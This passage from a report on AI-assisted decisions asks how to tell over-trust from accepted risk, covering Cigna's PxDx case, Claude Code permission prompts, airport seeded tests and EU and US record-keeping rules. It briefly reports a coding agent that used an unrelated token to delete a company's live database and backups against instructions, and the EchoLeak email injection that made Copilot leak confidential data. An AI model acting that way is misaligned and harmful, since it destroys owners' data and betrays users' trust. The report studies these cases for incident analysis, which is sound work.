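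Productivity targets may also explain fast decisions. A later ProPublica report, reposted by PNHP, a doctors' group that supports public health insurance, covered Cigna's prior authorization reviews, which are separate from PxDx. Company dashboards from early 2022 listed four minutes for each review, and some medical directors complained that they couldn't do a good job in that time. A doctor with such a target might follow software without trusting it, as might an employee under the 1% rule alleged in the UnitedHealth lawsuit.

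Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California considered health plans that promised a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. The court held that this could not mean letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". At that stage the court had to assume the patients' allegations were true, so it made no finding about how doctors used Cigna's PxDx software. Its reasoning also concerned the plans' wording, which a doctor could breach whether or not she trusted the software.

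Under the same order, three patients lost their claims about PxDx because Cigna had no PxDx denial letters for them. A Cigna medical officer had stated that every such denial produces a letter, and the patients offered no evidence against this. Without that statement, the missing letters would have been much weaker evidence. Similarly, if the analyst's log contains no entry for opening the sister's letter, the reviewer has to establish that the software records every opening, including previews and printed copies, before concluding that the analyst never opened it.

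In May 2025, Cigna (2025) denied the allegation about 1.2-second reviews and denied that PxDx is an algorithm, but admitted using it to decide whether some services were medically necessary. The case was still ongoing in August 2026. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages and lawyers had begun questioning its staff under oath. That testimony may reveal more about what the doctors believed than the timings can.

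### Coding agents and the choice to stop checking

AI coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's computer, produce even more approvals. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, traditionally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. The company takes this as a sign that many people click through without reviewing them.

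To interpret a developer's 97% approval rate, investigators need to know which commands were dangerous. Suppose she receives 1,000 prompts, 30 of them for dangerous commands. If she rejects exactly those 30, she approves 97% and makes no mistakes. A colleague who gets the same prompts, rejects 30 harmless commands and allows all the dangerous ones also approves 97%.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they don't approve everything. But they may reject a plan because they would rather build something differently, which makes the gap between 3% and 39% a poor measure of how carefully they read the prompts.

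An experiment by Anthropic provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the time when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic was arguing for an automated check to replace most prompts, and its check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in an artificial environment with no code of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful, though knowing that someone was evaluating them may have had the opposite effect. The decline over a session fits growing trust, fatigue or impatience to finish. The result is strong evidence that the testers weren't catching dangerous commands, but it doesn't show how many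 noticed the danger and approved the commands anyway.

Developers can also turn the prompts off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an option called "dangerously-skip-permissions", which disables all permission prompts and which the company calls unsafe in most situations. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed. If a log shows that a developer typed that option, she chose to work without this safeguard and had to type the word "dangerously" to do so. This is much clearer evidence of risk acceptance than a click on "approve" that follows many others.

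It is still incomplete. She may have typed the option because she thought Claude never did anything dangerous, in which case she over-trusted it despite the warning. She may also have accepted the risk of losing some test files without considering that the agent could reach her employer's customer database. Her employer's rules determine whether she was entitled to take that risk. Administrators can set the mode for a whole organisation, so the decision may not have been hers.

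Other ways of reducing the prompts leave a more ambiguous record. According to Anthropic, nearly half of active command-line users had created a rule letting certain commands run without asking, and many of these rules allow any command that starts Python. Such a rule is almost as permissive as allowing everything, because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. But a developer might reasonably think she has approved one harmless tool.

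Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on several Claude plans have used the automated check by default. An investigator who finds a session without prompts therefore needs to know whether the developer, an administrator or Anthropic chose that setting. It would be evidence that the developer decided to stop checking only if the developer chose it.

### Planting known errors

Anthropic's experiment was a seeded test, in which someone puts known errors into a person's work and counts how many the person catches. Many airports routinely do this with threat image projection software. It adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then reveals that it was a test.

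For an incident review, the main advantage is that the results date from before the incident, so hindsight can't change them.

The largest body of evidence on how well such tests work comes from airport security. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the scores with results from covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of success in the covert tests. But screeners found 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they found of the planted images. Scores on planted images are therefore better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real threats they will catch.

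One person's score can also depend on luck, because some planted images are much harder than others. Researchers measure this with reliability, which is the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in performance. Buser and colleagues found that an established formula predicted how reliability rises when each person takes k times as many tests:

new reliability = (k × old reliability) ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

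In the first six months, 93 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a rough comparison of groups. Researchers recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for an individual. Reaching 0.8 in that period took 159 images, 1.71 times as many ((1.71 × 0.7) ÷ (1 + 0.71 × 0.7) ≈ 0.8). Over the whole four years, it took an average of 214 images. Reaching 0.8 became harder as screeners' scores approached the maximum, because the scores no longer distinguished the best screeners from one another.

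The benefits agency would struggle to reach those numbers. If it planted errors in 2.9% of cases, as the airport did, an analyst who handles 400 flags a month would receive about 12 a month and need around 18 months to reach 214. But a reviewer who only wants to know whether she was catching most errors or hardly any needs far fewer planted errors. If she normally catches 80% of errors, her chance of catching two or fewer out of 12 is less than one in 100,000. A score that low would be convincing evidence that she wasn't checking properly, provided that the planted errors were no harder to catch than real ones.

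Planted errors can also be too easy to spot because they may look artificial. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) gave 83 screeners a set of 600 images from an airport's system. About one in six contained a visible flaw, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Such misalignment made the threats easier to spot, but the overall effect was small. They estimated that without it, screeners would have missed 12.8% of planted threats instead of 11.7%.

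The tests also change the behaviour they measure. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to look for a letter T that appeared in only 10% of displays. The students found more of these rare targets when the researchers planted extra ones and gave feedback on them. When there were two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the planted ones matched the real ones. If the agency planted flags that a loan letter disproved, its analysts might get better at noticing loans but no better at noticing that the system had confused two people with the same name.

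This is a good reason to use seeded tests, but it limits what a reviewer can infer from tests that began after the incident. An analyst who does well on them may have become more careful because of them. Relying too much on the tests creates another danger. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as planted images may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no test. The agency would also have to make sure that approving a planted flag could not stop anyone's payment. In Anthropic's study, approving the dangerous command never ran it.

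A low score on planted errors doesn't by itself distinguish over-trust from accepted risk, because an analyst who tolerates errors will let planted ones through too. A high score can be more informative. If the analyst caught 11 of 12 planted errors in the month before the claimant lost his flat, and the system confirmed to her each time that the flag was false, she is very unlikely to have believed that flags needed no checking. Either the error in his case was harder to spot or she had some other reason to approve it.

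The agency could learn more by asking the analyst, after each planted flag but before revealing that it was a test, how likely she thought the flag was to be wrong. If she approved the flag and answers "1%", she trusted it too much, but if she answers "40%", she knew she was taking a risk.

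## What records must an AI-assisted workflow keep?

An organisation that wants to tell over-trust from accepted risk has to choose records that answer three questions about the analyst: what she believed the error rate was, whether she doubted this case, and whether she had the authority to run the risk. Software tends to log what is easy to capture, such as clicks and times, but asking her how likely a flag is to be wrong takes a few seconds and can reveal more about her beliefs than a month of click data.

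| What a reviewer needs to know | What to keep |
|---|---|
| What the person believed | The error rates, limits and training the organisation gave her, with dates; her own estimate for this case |
| What the person saw | The output as displayed, with its confidence score, warnings, model version and the age of the data |
| What the person did | Any judgement she made before seeing the output; the evidence she opened; overrides and reasons |
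| What the organisation allowed | Time targets, workload, and her authority to refuse or refer a case |
| What someone above her accepted | A dated risk acceptance record with the error rate, scope, signatory and expiry |

A notice about the error rate shows what the benefits agency told its analysts, but not whether they understood it. A short quiz a few days later would be better evidence. It could cover how many flags in 100 are wrong and which kinds of claim the system handles badly.

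The agency also has to define what it counts as a wrong output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses a hypothetical hiring system whose maker treats a result as unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's. If the system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the output fails the maker's test. The employer might still judge the choice fair, and a court would apply discrimination law instead. If nobody wrote down which standard applied, a reviewer can't establish whether the person who approved the list followed a wrong output.

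The agency should save what the analyst's screen displayed as well as the data behind it. A confidence score of 0.81 in the database is poor evidence that she knew the score if she had to open a second tab to see it.

The judgement she makes before seeing the output is the hardest item to collect, because the system has already flagged everything in her queue. The agency could mix in some unflagged claims and, for one flag in twenty, hide the flag until she has recorded her own view. At 400 flags a month, that would give about 240 first judgements a year. Most incidents would fall outside the sample, but a reviewer could see how often she abandons a correct judgement after seeing the flag.

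### A filled-in record

This specimen covers the claimant whose sister lent him money. All the details are invented.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| What she believed | 10 January: the agency told analysts that 5% of flags are wrong and that the system can't recognise family loans. 14 January: she answered quiz questions on both points correctly. 12 March, 10:03:40: asked how likely this flag was to be wrong, she entered 30%. |
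| What she saw | 12 March, 10:02:10: "Probable fraud: deposits exceed declared income". Score 0.81, no warning, model version 3.2, bank data up to 28 February. |
| What she did | First judgement: not collected for this case. Opened the bank statement for 25 seconds and the sister's letter for 40. 10:03:52: approved. Reason chosen from a list: "income mismatch". |
| What the agency allowed | Target of 20 flags a day, with 31 waiting. Analysts must refer any flag they think at least 10% likely to be wrong. Referrals do not count towards the target. |
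| What her manager accepted | 5 January: the head of the fraud unit accepted up to 20 wrongly stopped payments a month, for claimants with regular wages. She relied on a trial in which 5% of flags were wrong, and assumed that analysts would catch four in five of those. Expires 30 June, or earlier if wrong stops reach 30 in a month. |

This record lets a reviewer answer all three questions. The analyst knew the general error rate, thought this flag was six times as likely to be wrong as the average one, and was required by the agency's rule to refer it. She knowingly took a risk she had no authority to take. The agency had also given her a reason to take it, because a referral would have put her behind on her target. If the agency only disciplined her, the next analyst would have the same reason not to refer a flag.

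Without the 30% estimate, the rest of the record would fit either automation bias or deliberate risk acceptance. Her quiz answers show that she knew flags could be wrong, but not that she doubted this one. She had the letter open for 40 seconds, but she may not have taken it in. She might have chosen "income mismatch" because she was certain or because she was in a hurry.

If the referral rule were missing from the records, the reviewer would know that she took a risk but not whether the agency had told her to take it. Without the manager's signed acceptance, the reviewer couldn't tell whether the manager had tolerated some wrong stops or had never thought about them.

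### Will people fill it in honestly?

Analysts might type 5% every time to dismiss the question, as the doctors in Riyadh typed nonsense to close an alert. The agency can test for this by rechecking some flags. If an analyst has rated 50 flags as 30% likely to be wrong, about 15 should be wrong. If only two or three are, her estimates are no better than the general error rate.

Asking less often might produce more thoughtful answers, but if the agency asks about one flag in ten, nine in ten incidents will have no estimate. It could instead ask whenever a mistake might cause someone to lose their home, and only occasionally otherwise.

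Fear is a harder problem, because an analyst who enters an estimate of 30% and then approves the flag has created evidence against herself. That gives her a strong reason to enter 3% instead. The US law that keeps accident board reports out of civil suits does not make an organisation's own logs secret, so the agency can't honestly promise that nobody else will see her answer. It can promise that a high estimate followed by a referral will never count against her, and start counting referrals towards the target.

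Managers have a similar reason to keep quiet. A claimant's lawyer could use a signed document accepting 20 wrongly stopped payments a month as evidence, so a cautious legal department might advise the head of the unit to leave the number out. This is a good argument for making the record compulsory, because if it is voluntary, an organisation that measures its errors may fare worse in court than one that avoids measuring them.

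Staff may also object that logging every document they open is surveillance. The objection is reasonable, because managers could use the log to rank them by speed. Analysts would then learn to leave letters open on the screen while they did something else, making the log less reliable as evidence of what they read. The agency could lock the detailed log until there is an incident or a complaint, and give managers only team totals in the meantime.

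*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) recommends collecting only the data needed to detect and document incidents, and replacing names with codes where possible. But it cites research showing that attackers can recover sensitive information from data protected in this way. In a team of six analysts, anyone with the shift rota could probably match the codes to names.

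### What the EU AI Act requires

The main record-keeping duties in the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems. These include systems that public authorities use to grant or withdraw benefits, so the fraud system would probably count. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. An agency that bought its system would be the deployer.

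| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Provider | Manage risks throughout the system's life and judge whether the residual risk is acceptable |
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically |
| 13 | Provider | Supply instructions that include the system's accuracy and known limits |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it, stay aware of automation bias and override it |
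| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign oversight to competent people with training, authority and support; keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities and investigate them |

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They worry that providers will treat it as a duty to insert a warning about automation bias, and argue that it should require measures that work. They point out that deployers control several causes of automation bias, such as workload, although the Act mentions the bias only among providers' duties. They think the training and support that Article 26 requires should cover automation bias too.

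Even so, the Act does not require the agency to prove that an analyst understood the error rate. Amendments adopted in July 2026 also changed the general duty on staff AI literacy, so that organisations must take measures to support it but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

The logs that Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires mainly concern the system. They must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates, but the Act doesn't generally require a copy of the screen, a list of the documents someone opened or a reason for each approval.

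It goes further for remote biometric identification, which includes matching faces in a crowd against a database. For these systems, the log must include:

- when each use started and ended
- the database that the system searched
- the input that produced a match
- the people who verified the result

At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities where two checks would be disproportionate. This is the closest the Act comes to recording people's part in a decision. But two names in a log don't prove that both people looked carefully. In Skitka's experiments, students who monitored in pairs did no better than those who worked alone. The log would be better evidence if each person entered their answer before seeing the other's.

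The six-month minimum is short for harm that develops slowly. Suppose the agency stops a payment in March, the claimant loses his flat in July, and he complains in October. If the agency keeps logs only for the minimum period, it may have already deleted the log from March.

Article 73 has a similar gap, because many harmful mistakes may never lead to a report. A "serious incident" includes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A wrongful eviction might qualify as such a breach. Sidhu and colleagues note that the definition is based on actual harm and leaves out near misses, such as a wrong flag that an analyst caught in time. Reports are due within two days for serious and irreversible infrastructure disruption, ten for a death and fifteen for most other cases.

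The provider has to notify the authorities, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains. The European Commission has published draft guidance and a reporting template to help providers prepare. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the Commission at first asks for little about causes, with questions such as "What went wrong with the system?" Definitive root causes can wait for the final report. That is sensible when the facts are still unclear. But the provider has an interest in blaming an over-trusting analyst, so the authorities would need the agency's records to check the provider's account.

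Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed Articles 9, 12, 13, 14, 19 and 26 to two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as deciding on benefits
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of the regulated products they belong to, such as medical devices

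Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Until then, an agency that already uses its fraud system might have no duty under the Act to keep these logs.

Article 73 of the Act was not postponed, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system were postponed, so Article 73 may have little practical effect before December 2027.

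### What US federal agencies must do

In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, issued rules for US federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21. Under the memorandum, AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices for such systems, including testing before use, a written impact assessment, continued monitoring, operator training, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. The impact assessment must also address who accepts the risk.

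An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of these practices for a particular system, but must put the decision in writing and base it on a risk assessment of that system in its context. The officer must find that following the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must also track waivers, report them to the budget office and publish a summary.

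A waiver is good evidence that a named official deliberately chose to do without a safeguard, but that is different from accepting a known error rate. If the official waives testing, the agency may never learn how often the system is wrong. It would then be hard to argue that anyone had made an informed decision to accept its errors, as ISO's definition of risk acceptance requires.

The memorandum does not cover AI in national security systems, so it presumably wouldn't apply to a targeting platform such as Maven. The table compares the memorandum's coverage with the AI Act's.

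| Part of the record | EU AI Act | US budget office memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| What the person believed | Covers instructions on accuracy and limits, awareness of automation bias, and training. Omits what the person understood or thought about the case. | Covers training and assessment of operators. Omits what the person thought about the case. |
| What the person saw | Covers automatic system logs. Omits the screen as displayed. | Covers testing and monitoring of the system. Omits a log of each display. |
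| What the person did | Covers who verified a remote biometric match. Omits first judgements, evidence opened and reasons. | Covers human oversight in general. Omits a log of each decision. |
| What the organisation allowed | Covers authority and support for overseers. Omits time targets and workload. | Covers accountability for oversight. Omits time targets and workload. |
| What someone above accepted | Covers the provider's judgement of residual risk. Omits a signed acceptance by the deployer, with an error rate and expiry. | Covers risk acceptance in the impact assessment, and written waivers. Omits a required limit on errors. |

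The US rules do more than the EU rules to document what senior officials accepted, but less to document what the system did. Neither set of rules requires an agency to record how likely an analyst thought it was that a particular output was wrong.

Laux and Ruschemeier expect automation bias to be difficult to prove in court because one decision is rarely enough evidence. They think lawyers will probably need expert witnesses, who could examine what the overseers had learned about the bias and check the times of their decisions for signs of inattention. But with only those records, an expert might be able to establish that nobody checked the AI's output, but not why.

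### Proposals for better incident records

Researchers have proposed much fuller records, though most of them concern the machine. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt methods that investigators use to study human error in accidents. They sort the causes of an incident into three groups:

- system factors, such as flawed training data
- contextual factors, such as malicious instructions hidden on a web page
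- cognitive errors, meaning observable failures in how an AI agent takes in information, interprets it, makes decisions or acts

Under one proposal, developers and deployers would keep an agent's complete inputs and outputs, its written reasoning, its tool use and a history of changes to the system, so that investigators can identify the causes of an incident. Incident reports could contain a redacted version of these records, and investigators could request the full logs. However, an agent's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced its action.

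One case study is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. The public notices described the flaw but left out the logs that would explain why Copilot complied. No one had to approve anything, so the agent's records would cover most of what investigators needed. If a user had approved the transfer, investigators would also need to know what the user saw and whether the user suspected an attack.

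Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim*, approach the problem from the position of a company that wants its insurer to pay for an AI-related loss. Their test is whether an outsider could establish what happened "without relying on the insured's memory or narrative". This is a sensible standard for incident reviews too, given the pilots who remembered cues that had never existed. The records must let that outsider work out:

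- which version and settings of the AI system were running
- the instructions and information it was working from
- the limits placed on it at the time
- its output or action
- the way this led to the loss

Under one proposal, companies would keep a record of each run that nobody can alter afterwards, including the model version, settings, prompt, tool use and output. They would also keep evidence of approvals, but the proposal doesn't include a record of what the person who approved an action believed.

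Even a perfect log of an AI agent's actions may not show whether the people responsible for it over-trusted it or knowingly accepted a risk. In April 2026, an AI coding agent reportedly deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a software company, in nine seconds. The agent had instructions not to touch live data, but it found an access token, created for unrelated work, that allowed the deletion. Nobody could realistically have intervened in nine seconds, so a reviewer would have to look at earlier decisions. If someone left the token where the agent could find it because they thought the agent would always obey instructions, they over-trusted it. If they knew what the token could do but thought it too much trouble to restrict, they accepted a risk.

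Leung and colleagues make a similar distinction for the whole company. A company might knowingly carry a risk while it looks for suitable insurance, or it might wrongly believe that its policy already covers the risk. They record the second situation with a separate yes-or-no entry. The benefits agency could add a similar entry to its risk acceptance record, stating whether the head of the unit knew how many wrong flags analysts were catching.

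Sidhu and colleagues focus more on the organisation. Besides technical logs, they recommend keeping registers of the risks an organisation has assumed and records of its safeguards, oversight and approval procedures. These would help a reviewer work out which risks managers had accepted and who had the authority to refuse them. They also point out that AI has no widely adopted system for recording near misses, which other high-risk industries collect routinely. At the benefits agency, a record of a wrong flag that an analyst caught would help show what analysts can notice when they have enough time.

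The report form proposed by Sidhu and colleagues has a field for suspected causes, with options including "user behaviour", "organisational context" and "governance or policy gaps". A framework from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) includes "overreliance" as a category. Such categories make incidents easier to count, but someone completing a form within days would have to choose one before anybody had interviewed the analyst. Sidhu and colleagues already ask reporters to mark dates and the number of people affected as known, estimated or unknown. The same labels would suit a person's state of mind, and "unknown" would often be the accurate choice in a first report.

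### Who holds the evidence, and for how long?

An organisation may not be able to collect all of these records itself. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) imagine a financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's maker can examine its internal workings and training data. The firm has the prompts, logs and records of the assistant's actions, but can't inspect the model. An outside regulator may see only the inputs and outputs, so it can be much less confident about the cause.

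Like the financial firm, the benefits agency could save what its analyst saw but might not know whether the supplier had updated the model the night before. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list reliable proof of which version was running as an unsolved problem. They also warn that some of the most useful evidence, such as the exact text a model received, may exist only briefly. The agency has to save its record when the analyst makes the decision, because it may be unable to recreate the output after a complaint.

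Leung and colleagues would deal with part of this through contracts that require the supplier to disclose model versions, keep logs and hand over evidence after an incident. They treat the lack of such terms as a weakness in the buyer's control of the system, even if the buyer's own logs are good. An organisation that uses AI features in ordinary office software may have little bargaining power, but it can at least find out which logs the supplier lets it export.

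Storage is a smaller obstacle for a simple workflow. If the saved screen for each flag is 0.2 megabytes, 2,000 flags a month would need 400 megabytes, or about 5 gigabytes a year. The logs of AI agents can be far larger and full of personal data. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a default period, extending that period when an incident needs investigation, and setting a longer one from the start for riskier uses such as financial decisions. They cite Anthropic, which at the time kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after it detected a breach of its usage policies. Some approved customers could arrange for it to keep nothing.

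Keeping records for only 30 days would not help the evicted claimant, who complained seven months after the decision. Leung and colleagues instead tie retention to the deadlines for insurance claims and lawsuits, which can be years long. They would keep only what is needed to reconstruct a loss, replace names with codes, and store the key to those codes separately. The agency would still hold sensitive information about claimants for longer, so it would need to justify each item it kept.

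Some records will have to stay secret because they contain military intelligence or a supplier's trade secrets. An organisation can still make later changes to them detectable. When it creates a record, it can use software to compute a short digital fingerprint of the contents and send that to an outside auditor. If anyone then alters even one character, the record will no longer match the fingerprint. The auditor learns nothing about the contents and can't tell whether the original entry was honest. But if the military had done this before the Minab strike, an investigator could at least check whether anyone had gone back after the children died and rewritten the reason for dismissing a warning.
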